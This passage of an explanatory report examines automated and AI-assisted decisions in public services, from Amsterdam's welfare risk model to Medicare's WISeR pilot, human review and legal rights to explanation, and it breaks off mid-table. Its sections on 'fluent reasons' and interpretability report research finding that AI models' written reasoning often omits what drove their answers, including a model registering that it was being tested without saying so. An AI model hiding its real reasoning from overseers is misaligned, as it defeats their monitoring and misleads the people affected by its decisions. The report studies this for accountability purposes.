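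Smart Check was about as open as a learned model can be, which is why outsiders know so much about its failure. But nobody could tell from the formula how it would treat the next group of applicants. The public record is also misleading. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the city's claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff do.

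### Offices that do not know what they have bought

Amsterdam at least knew it had a model and what was in it. Diletta Huyskes found much less openness in Italy. In *The Machinery of Government*, she argues that institutions often cause opacity, even when the technology is simple. She approached 35 people involved in automating public services, and only 14 agreed to an interview. She also drew on freedom of information requests by Privacy Network, a campaign group in which she held a senior role.

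One major agency replied that it "did not use algorithms, only computer systems", and therefore had nothing to disclose. This may have been evasion, but her interviewees suggest that agencies often buy finished products from vendors who approach them, and may not realise that these products contain algorithms. The agencies then have little reason to hire people who could examine the products, so they depend on the vendor for the next one too. An interviewee from the data protection authority said that some offices refuse to release a privacy assessment because they never carried one out.

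Huyskes identifies six barriers to transparency: broad legal exemptions, lack of awareness and skill, private interests, poor planning, fear of being held accountable, and resistance to change. Burrell's categories of secrecy and missing skill cover several of these, but here the officials who are supposed to supervise the system are among those who lack the skill.

Most of the Italian systems used simple, hand-written rules. In 2015 one of them helped assign about 100,000 teachers to permanent posts and sent many to schools far from where they had asked to work. Teachers could not find out how it had calculated their scores. An administrative court criticised the ministry in 2019 for leaving the decisions to software without human checks. The ministry supplied the full code when Privacy Network asked for it in 2022, so the mathematics had not prevented earlier disclosure.

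Fourteen interviews, with people found partly through personal referrals, cannot show how common each problem is. Huyskes treats the refusals as evidence of opacity, though some people may have been too busy, or reluctant to talk to a campaigner. The agency's strange reply and the ministry's release of the code are stronger evidence because they do not depend on anyone's opinion.

### Whether human judgement is any clearer

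When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers. The city had also tested the caseworkers and found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said in the Pulitzer Center article that going back was also a decision, in favour of a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials.

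A caseworker's judgment can be harder to examine than a model's. She may not know why an application struck her as suspicious, and may think of the reason she writes down only afterwards, and nobody can check. A model can score the same application twice with one fact changed, which shows whether that fact affects the score, and it can do this for ten thousand applications in an afternoon. A caseworker can't judge the same file afresh because she remembers it. Amsterdam found its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model and wanted something to compare it with.

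But a testable model is no safer than a caseworker if nobody tests it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to see whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups more often, and France's family benefits agency had never audited its model for bias. Testers also need reliable data on outcomes, including for people the model did not flag. An agency that investigates only high scorers will never learn how many errors it missed among the rest.

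Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, warned that correcting a model for migrants as a whole might leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Bias is harder to detect in these smaller groups, even with good tests, because each further division leaves fewer cases to examine.

The comparison with human judgement is weakest when one person wants to know why she lost. *The Problem of Opacity* explains that in common law systems the legal basis of a judgment binds lower courts, and that appeal courts look for errors. A judge may have hidden motives, but her written reasons have to support the result, and a higher court can overturn it if they don't. A risk score comes with no comparable reasons for a court to examine. Testing may show that the model is accurate on average, but it doesn't show whether a particular parent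 owes money.

The reply therefore works better for choosing whom to check than for deciding who is entitled to a benefit, provided that someone tests the choices and a check does little harm to innocent people. The Dutch childcare checks failed that last condition badly. De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam could build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Anyone it picked by mistake would get an unnecessary letter.

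## When language models and AI agents handle the file

The Dutch risk models flagged claims for checking, and people did the rest of the work. A language model can do much of that work. It can read a doctor's note or a tenancy agreement, summarise it, compare it with a rule and draft the decision letter. An AI agent can also fetch records from another department and pass its results to the next system. Older software could use a claimant's explanation only if a designer had provided a field for it, so language models could help people whose circumstances don't fit the form.

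The agency usually gets the model from an outside company, which trained it for general use. As Rystrøm and colleagues point out in their typology, the agency then cannot fully inspect or control the model. If the results are discriminatory, the cause may be the training data, the model's design or the agency's own instructions, and it is hard to tell which.

### One file in five steps

Imagine the woman in the refuge applies to an office where five agents handle her claim, one after another. She uploads a form, proof of her pre-settled status and a letter from her child's school.

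1. Intake: the first agent identifies the documents and extracts names and dates.
2. Summary: the second condenses everything to one page. It treats the school letter as family background and leaves it out.
3. Assessment: the third compares that page with the rules on residence and finds only pre-settled status.
4. Decision: the fourth refuses the claim because she has no qualifying right to reside.
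5. Letter: the fifth explains the test, her status and why that status is not enough.

This letter is better than the one the department used, because it contains findings about her. But the refusal is wrong, even though the last three agents handled the page correctly. The letter doesn't mention the school, so she may assume the office considered her child and decided it made no difference.

If each of the five steps is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.97^5, or about 86%. About 14% of files therefore contain an error somewhere, which is 14,000 files in an office that handles 100,000. Longer chains do worse:

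| Accuracy of each step | Files with an error after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 99% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |

The share of wrong decisions could be lower. Some errors, such as a misspelt street, don't affect the decision, and a later step may correct an earlier error. Errors are also rarely independent. If the same badly scanned files caused the errors at every step, as few as 3% of files might contain an error.

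Checking only the end of the chain helps little. If a supervisor compared every letter with the decision behind it and corrected every mismatch, the share of files with an error would fall only from 14% to about 11%. To find the missing school letter, she would have to compare the summary with the original documents, which she could do only if the office had kept both.

The same arithmetic applies to five clerks. A clerk who wondered why a mother's file contained nothing about her children could ask the colleague who prepared it. An agency can design its agents to send such questions back, but somebody has to think of this in advance.

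### Fluent reasons

A claimant who asks a language model why it refused her claim will get a fluent answer. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that this answer may not reflect the real basis of the decision, and that persuasive wording can make it look authoritative anyway. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what produced the result.

In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. The hint was mentioned in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.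 In a benefits office, an old note calling a claimant "difficult" might similarly change a decision without appearing in the stated reasons.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues tested models on ordinary questions without hints. They asked whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself this way in 13% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 0.04% when it reasoned before answering.

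The same Claude model did badly on one test and very well on the other. The first test counted only cases where a planted hint had worked. The second could detect only contradictions, so it would miss an unmentioned influence that pushed both answers in a consistent direction. Neither test measured the error rate for decision letters, and companies have since replaced all these models.

Newer models may be harder to check by reading their written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

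A court arguably needs only reasons that support the result, as with human officials, and not an account of what caused the decision. This argument is good where the rule has clear conditions, as with the right to reside, but weaker where the law leaves room for judgement, because the stated reasons might support either outcome. In such a case, a claimant who answers the stated objection may lose again because of the old note, which she has never seen. The agency could test whether the note affected the decision by deleting it and running the case again several times, since a model's answers can vary between runs.

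### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to get around this problem by studying a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that make up its internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn activations into text and another to rebuild the activations from that text. If the second copy succeeds, the text presumably contains much of the original information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested but its written output did not mention this. The researchers had to confirm these findings with other methods because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward text that is true or easy to understand.

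Other researchers study individual neurons, the small units that make up a model. Nick Cammarata at Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main function. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks this work is important but partly overstated. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than software trained on labelled examples.

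Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, and Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier, and that Anthropic already uses tools that do this to monitor its models in production. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes Google DeepMind's similar move away from full reverse-engineering in 2025.

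These tools need access to the model's activations, which a benefits agency normally won't have if it rents a closed model from a vendor. An open model would provide that access. But the researchers are mostly trying to catch dangerous or deceptive behaviour, and telling a claimant which document decided her case would take further work.

### Summaries that drop facts

An omission from a summary is harder to catch than a false statement, because it gives the reader nothing to check. The school letter in the five-step example disappeared because the summary came before the legal assessment. Nobody could know which facts mattered until somebody had considered all the ways of qualifying.

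*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "discretionary micro-decisions" for an agent's choices about what to include and how to present it. An official who reads only the agent's summary may believe she is deciding the case when the agent has already left out a fact that would have changed her mind.

An agency could reduce the risk by giving the summarising agent a checklist of every right to reside, or by having the assessment agent search the original papers. Links from each sentence to its source would help a reader check what the summary contains. The summary would also need to list the documents it did not use, because the links wouldn't help her notice omissions.

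### Updates that change decisions

The Social Security Administration changed how a rule worked in practice by changing its eCAT software, but somebody chose that change and could describe it. Switching to a new version of a language model can change thousands of borderline judgements without anyone considering each one. For example, the old version might have treated "struggles with stairs" in a doctor's letter as evidence of limited mobility, and the new one might not.

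If an update changes 2% of outcomes at an agency that decides 500,000 cases a year, it affects 10,000 people. The agency might not notice, because if 5,000 of them now lose and 5,000 now win, the overall refusal rate stays the same.

Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", a legal test for when an update amounts to amending the rule the system applies. If an update met the test, the agency would have to follow a formal procedure. The agency would also keep a dossier on each system, with its purpose, versions, evaluations and monitoring. To apply such a test, an agency would have to run the old and new versions on the same files and compare the results, and someone would have to decide whether a difference of, say, 2% is "material".

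The old version of the model also matters for appeals, which a tribunal may hear many months after the decision. If the vendor has withdrawn that version by then, nobody can rerun the case to find out whether a particular document affected the decision.

### Records too long to read

Agents can record everything they do, including each search, each document they open and each message to another agent. This is a fuller record than most human offices keep. But if each file produces 20 pages of logs, 100,000 files produce two million pages. At two minutes a page, reading them would take almost 67,000 hours, or a year's work for 39 people.

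Sampling solves part of this problem. If auditors thoroughly check 500 random files and the true error rate is 14%, their estimate will usually be within about three percentage points of it, which is close enough for the agency's managers to see that something is badly wrong. But the auditors will have found only about 70 of the 14,000 files with errors, and the other affected claimants will still have the letters they were sent. The agency can have another model read the remaining logs, but people would then have to check that model's work too.

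The logs may also leave out the most important part, the model's reasoning. If a model reaches its conclusion without writing that reasoning out, as Lindsey describes, an auditor could read all 20 pages without finding it.

### How far governments have gone

The US federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office defines a use as high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency that regards a tool as advisory might therefore not class it as high-impact. The inventory counts each use once, whether it is a small pilot or a system that handles millions of cases. It also covers many kinds of AI, so the total doesn't show how many of the systems are language models.

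New York City's MyCity chatbot used a language model to answer business owners' questions about local rules. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, the city did not test the chatbot enough for this purpose, and it wrongly told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. An employer could have checked this against the law, but one who trusted the answer would have had no reason to.

Estonia's government assistant, Bürokratt, began as a chatbot with hand-written rules. The government is adding a language model that can look up information in public databases to answer complicated questions. In the long term, Bürokratt is supposed to coordinate the AI agents of different government agencies. This could save citizens from working out which office to contact. But several agencies' systems could also produce a single answer together, and if it's wrong, citizens will need to know which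 agency to complain to.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare, the American federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or disabled, had rarely required patients to get approval before treatment. Since January 2026 it has tested AI-assisted approval in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). The programme covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections into the spine and skin substitutes for wounds. The government had good reason to look at skin substitutes, because average spending per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

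Six technology companies run the reviews, one in each state. *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), says a doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. CMS wants automatic approvals wherever possible, but a human clinician must review every refusal.

The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, so an approval earns them nothing. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases the payment for refusing an advance request on the average regional cost of the service. CMS adjusts the payment for accuracy and speed, and doesn't pay if the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued CMS for its records, found that low quality scores cut payments by only 5 to 10%. In a hypothetical case,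 a company with a 20% share would earn $200 for refusing a $1,000 service, or $180 after the largest cut. An actuary at CMS warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to a newsletter article critical of the programme, HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*.

CMS argues that other rules offset this incentive. A company must pay for handling every resubmission but can earn only one payment per patient for a given service. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a company from the programme. But the resubmission and appeal rules penalise a wrong refusal only if somebody contests it. If the patient gives up, the company keeps the money unless an audit finds the mistake.

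HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports a study in which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Relative to the other states, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other covered services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that did not need approval, so WISeR probably caused the fall. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the care that patients missed was wasteful or necessary.

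The records EFF obtained show many problems in the first few months. CMS expected answers within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix in Washington, refused more than it approved. Senator Cantwell's office published hospital association figures showing that the time to complete a procedure in Washington had risen from two weeks to between four and eight. Virtix refused an injection for Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in the state who had severe back pain, and getting it approved took another four weeks. Abe Sutton, the CMS official in charge of the programme, told reporters that it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care", according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

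Much of this looks like an ordinary rushed launch. A month before it, Innovaccer, the company handling requests in Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. CMS maintains that WISeR does not change Medicare's coverage rules. But a patient's chances of approval evidently depended on which company handled the request and how complete its software was, neither of which patients could have learned from the rules.

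AI's role is much less clear. EFF says little is known about how the companies' systems work, including what data they were trained on. It asked for any tests of accuracy, bias or invented facts. The records it lists so far include contracts, audit rules, status reports and the companies' applications, but no such tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the companies rely on language models, or whether software recommended refusing Edgerly's injection or a clinician reached that conclusion unaided.

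### What agent benchmarks leave out

An agency choosing an AI agent may look at its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing systems. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm and colleagues used research on public administration to work out what such a test should contain. It should use realistic public-sector tasks, linked into a process in which one step depends on another. It should also report what the system costs to run and whether it treats different groups fairly.

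A search of about 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks found none that met all these criteria. Only 20.7% reported costs, 1.9% reported fairness, and one paper reported both. Just eight benchmarks tested a linked process relevant to the public sector. These covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security, so none would show how an agent handles a benefit claim. An agent could score 97% on separate tests of summarising and legal assessment, but those scores would not show how errors build up when one task feeds into the next.

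The researchers had a language model classify the papers and checked its labels against their own on a sample of 54. The labels matched poorly on which benchmarks tested a linked process. The model could have missed a complete benchmark. The researchers argue that this is unlikely because it generally applied the criteria more loosely than they did, but it applied the public-sector criterion more strictly, accepting 15.2% of papers where they accepted 23.5%. The shortage of fairness measures is probably real, since the labels matched well on that question. The search covered only published papers, and an agency may have run better tests privately.

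An agency could build a more useful test from cases in its own archive that a tribunal has overturned. Each one includes the original documents, the wrong decision and a reasoned correction. Running a file like the one from the refuge through all five steps would show whether the summary still includes what the school letter said.

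## What a human reviewer adds

An office whose agents did well on such a test would still make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a person who approves each decision or can overrule it. In Medicare's WISeR programme, for example, a clinician must review every refusal. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents that call for this kind of check, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict only fully automated decisions. Others require that officials be able to depart from the software's advice, and the strictest require "meaningful" review, which none of them defines precisely. Lawyers are still working out how to make supervision genuine and not merely symbolic, which is how Ferrari Zumbini describes the problem in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*.

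### What real review needs

In the case where an AI agent left the school letter out of its summary, a reviewer asked to approve the refusal would need the original documents and time to read them, because nothing in the summary shows that anything is missing. She would also need to know that a child's schooling can give the mother a right to reside. Finally, she would need the authority to award the benefit against the software's advice, without being penalised for using it.

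Robodebt's officers reportedly could not use evidence already on file, and assessors working with newer Australian software reportedly have no authority to overrule it.

A penalty for disagreeing is harder to spot, because no one has to intend it. Agreeing may take one click, while disagreeing may take a written explanation and a supervisor's approval. If managers see only how many cases each person has finished, as in the Danish offices, a careful reviewer looks slow. She also takes a personal risk when she overrules the software, since any mistake is then hers alone, whereas if she approves a wrong decision, she can say that the software made it.

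### Ninety-six seconds a case

Suppose the reviewer has to approve 300 cases in an eight-hour day. That leaves 96 seconds for each case if she never takes a break. She could read a one-page summary and skim the draft letter in that time, but she could not read the file. If a file has 20 pages and each page takes two minutes, she needs 40 minutes per case and can finish 12 a day. The office would need 25 reviewers for the same 300 cases, and paying them might cost more than the software saves.

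She could instead hurry through the easy cases. If 250 of them take 30 seconds each, she has about seven minutes for each of the other 50. This only works if she knows which 50 need her attention. Software can pick them, but it will tend to miss the cases where it is wrong and has flagged no uncertainty. The file with the missing school letter would have looked easy, because the summary, the assessment and the letter all agreed.

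Haste may make a reviewer trust the software more. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure seemed to increase people's reliance on automated advice. People relied on it less when they expected to answer to others for the decision.

### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make a person doubt it. A reviewer can show it by following bad advice from the software, or by missing a problem because it raised no alert.

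Three experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people in a public-sector setting follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. The first two had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the same teachers. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily in any of the three experiments.

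The second experiment found a different bias, which the researchers call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Such a reviewer would let through the errors that match her own prejudices. But the civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made these participants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, and such alertness might fade.

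Green reviews a wider body of research and is much more pessimistic. Many studies found that people, including experts, defer to automated systems, and that training reduces this tendency but doesn't eliminate it. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. Explaining a system's advice did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

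American judges often have the opposite problem. They frequently override risk scores that favour releasing a defendant before trial, which has increased the number of people detained. It is hard to say how many of these overrides were mistakes, because a judge may properly consider things that the score leaves out. Green also reports that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is harder to defend.

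The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The Dutch experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert. Someone who blindly followed both would show no automation bias on that measure, but would catch none of the algorithm's errors. The London figure compares officers' judgements with the truth, which is closer to what an agency needs to know.

Most of this evidence also concerns scores, matches and alerts. A language model instead gives the reviewer a finished letter with reasons in it. She can check those reasons against the file, but if the letter is well written, she may think she doesn't need to. Experiments with risk scores cannot show which effect is stronger.

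### When overruling makes things worse

A reviewer can also turn right decisions into wrong ones. Let *e* be the share of decisions the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of right decisions that she spoils. Her review reduces the total number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose she corrects 60% of the errors and spoils 4% of the right decisions. For 300 cases, the result depends heavily on how good the software is:

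| Wrong decisions by the software | Errors she corrects | Right decisions she spoils | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (20%) | 36 | 10 | 34 |
| 15 (5%) | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| 3 (1%) | 2 | 12 | 13 |

The reviewer nearly halves the errors of the worst system but more than quadruples those of the best. Real reviewers would probably overrule accurate software less often as they came to trust it, but they might also miss more of its remaining mistakes. The total also counts all errors equally. An agency might accept a few extra wrong awards if the reviewer prevented wrong refusals, and it could limit the harm from her mistakes by letting her change decisions only in the claimant's favour.

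A human reviewer helps most when the software is poor. Green argues that an agency with such software should fix it or stop using it rather than rely on officials to catch its mistakes.

How often a reviewer agrees with the software is a poor test of her work, although some official guidance treats a reviewer who almost always agrees as a rubber stamp. A reviewer who approves 99% of decisions may be inattentive or may be supervising a very accurate system. An agency could check whether she is paying attention by adding files with known errors to her caseload and counting how many she catches. It could also have a second person thoroughly check a sample of the cases she changed, to estimate how many correct decisions she made wrong.

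### Who gets the blame

Green's second objection is that requiring human review can make a bad system look acceptable. The Austrian employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when people raised concerns, it called the algorithm merely a "second opinion" that a human had to review.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned in a similar way when it allowed judges to use COMPAS, the commercial risk score. The court worried about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a sentence is useless. If it does change sentences, its accuracy matters, and a judge's freedom to ignore it does not make it more accurate.

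The reviewer is also a convenient person to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". He had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen the system.

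Responsibility is even less clear for a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the newspaper that American forces hit the school after an accumulation of smaller failures, including outdated intelligence that still classed the site as military, compressed planning, cuts to the staff who assess risks to civilians, and over-reliance on AI in the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders choose targets. Some personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven also uses Anthropic's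 Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (Manson and Chang, *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*). In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether a human had verified the target, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

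### Review that caught errors

The best reply to Green comes from Allegheny County, where staff on a child-welfare hotline use the 1-to-20 risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Because of a technical fault, the software showed some staff the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* works out what the score should have been and examines how staff dealt with these errors in real cases. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

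The hotline staff could notice a score that didn't fit because they had other information, including what the caller had told them. A reviewer who sees only an AI agent's summary has nothing to compare it with. The fault also produced errors that staff had a fair chance of noticing. They would probably have caught far fewer errors if the software had been unfair to poor families in a way that staff thought normal.

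Green accepts that better design could improve review. One promising method is to have the reviewer make a preliminary decision before she sees the software's. This fits the apartment experiments, in which showing people a model's workings no longer did harm once they had priced each apartment themselves. But the reviewer then has to do most of the original work again, which she can hardly do in 96 seconds. An agency could use this method for a random sample of cases, or for refusals only.

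Checking what happened after a decision can also help. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. If a benefits reviewer never hears that a tribunal has overturned one of her approvals, she has little chance to learn from it.

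Even an excellent reviewer can judge only whether the software got a particular case right, not whether the agency should be using it. Green would therefore require agencies to justify that choice in writing before they adopt an algorithm for important decisions, and to include evidence that any planned human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan, which could be slow and would add to the procedures that already make American government hard to follow. The demand for evidence is easier to meet. Before any patient's treatment depended on the review, an agency running a programme like WISeR could give clinicians past requests, including some that the software had wrongly marked for refusal, and measure how many of those errors they caught.

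## Notice, reasons and appeal: how people contest automated decisions

Once an agency has issued a decision, finding its mistakes is mostly up to the person who receives it. To contest the decision, that person has to learn that software was involved, get a reason they can respond to, and see the evidence behind it. They also have to reach someone with the authority to change the result, preferably before the decision causes further harm, such as unpaid rent.

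### A hearing before the money stops

American law on this goes back to *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about New York City residents whose welfare payments the city had stopped or was about to stop. The city gave seven days' notice with its reasons, and a recipient could ask a higher official to review the decision on paper. She could appear in person only at a hearing after the payments had ended. Because someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while she waited, the Supreme Court ruled five to three that holding the hearing so late denied her due process, the constitutional guarantee that the government will follow a fair procedure before it takes away a person's liberty or property.

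The court required the city to hold the hearing first. A recipient had to get timely notice with detailed reasons. She could speak for herself, bring a lawyer and question the witnesses against her. An impartial official had to decide based only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and state the reasons and the evidence relied on.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court declined to require an evidentiary hearing before the government stops disability benefits. To decide which procedures are required, judges now weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interests, including cost.

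Software makes it easier to give detailed notice but harder to question witnesses. In 1970 the witness might have been a caseworker who had visited the recipient's home. If a program produced the disputed figure, the only people who can answer questions about it may be the vendor's engineers, who won't be at the hearing.

### Learning that a machine was used

People can't challenge how a program works if they have never heard of it. In the UK, a computer may make a social security decision in place of an official, as long as an official is responsible for operating it. This rule, in *Decisions and Appeals*, the first part of the Social Security Act 1998, is older than most of the software now used under it. Counsel's *Good decision making* identifies six tools in the benefits system that the public has minimal information about. It also repeats CPAG's finding that the department has not published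 the code for universal credit, although a government standard requires it to.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to tell people about certain automated decisions when collecting their data and again on request. The first notice is often in a privacy policy, which people read, if at all, long before they have anything to dispute.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. Under the first two, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A benefits agency will usually rely on the third, so the person's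 protection depends largely on how well the national parliament wrote the safeguards. The GDPR's preamble lists human intervention and an explanation among the safeguards that should apply in every case, but the preamble is not binding on its own.

The word "solely" also lets an agency argue that Article 22 doesn't apply if an official approves each result, even if the official has only seconds to look at it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) partly closed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A fraud score that a benefits office nearly always follows might count too, though the case was about lending.

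### Getting a reason

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. When she asked how, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to a court in Vienna, it also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the actual assessment had found her not creditworthy.

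Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, even though the company had told CK nothing more. She went to court again, and this time the court asked the CJEU what a meaningful explanation must contain.

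The CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). The agency must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. It cannot excuse itself by pointing to the system's complexity. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court thus treated an overload of information as a failure to explain. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual, a statement of how different her data would have had to be to change the result.

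Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by "high-risk" systems the right to an explanation from the organisation using the system, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include software for assessing eligibility for public benefits. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the right covers decisions in which a human took part, so an agency can't avoid it by adding a reviewer. But the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A scheme that averaged incomes as Robodebt did would therefore probably fall outside Article 86, though Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply.

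It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect, and a court may have to decide. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments made in 2026, postponed the rules for the high-risk systems that Article 86 covers to 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. But according to the amended timetable in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the delay applies only to three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in another chapter. Article 86 therefore seems to have formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the postponed sections include the definition of "high-risk", so a claimant who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 may find that no system yet counts as high-risk.

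### Individual explanations, counterfactuals and audits

Say a phone company requires a credit score of 60. A customer gets 20 points for her age, 25 for the time she has lived at her address and 10 for her district, which makes 55. This invented example shows how different explanations would help her.

An individual explanation would list the three factors and what each contributed. She might then notice that the credit agency has recorded that she moved last year, when she moved six years ago. She would learn from a counterfactual that either five more years at her address or living across the river would have brought her to 65. The counterfactual is shorter and directs her to the facts that mattered.

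Neither would show her whether people in her district pay their bills less reliably. Finding that out would require an audit comparing the payment records of thousands of customers. If the audit showed that the district points have no basis, the agency could correct them for everyone, but it wouldn't reveal the mistake about her address.

| | What it reveals | Whom it helps most | What it can miss |
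|---|---|---|---|
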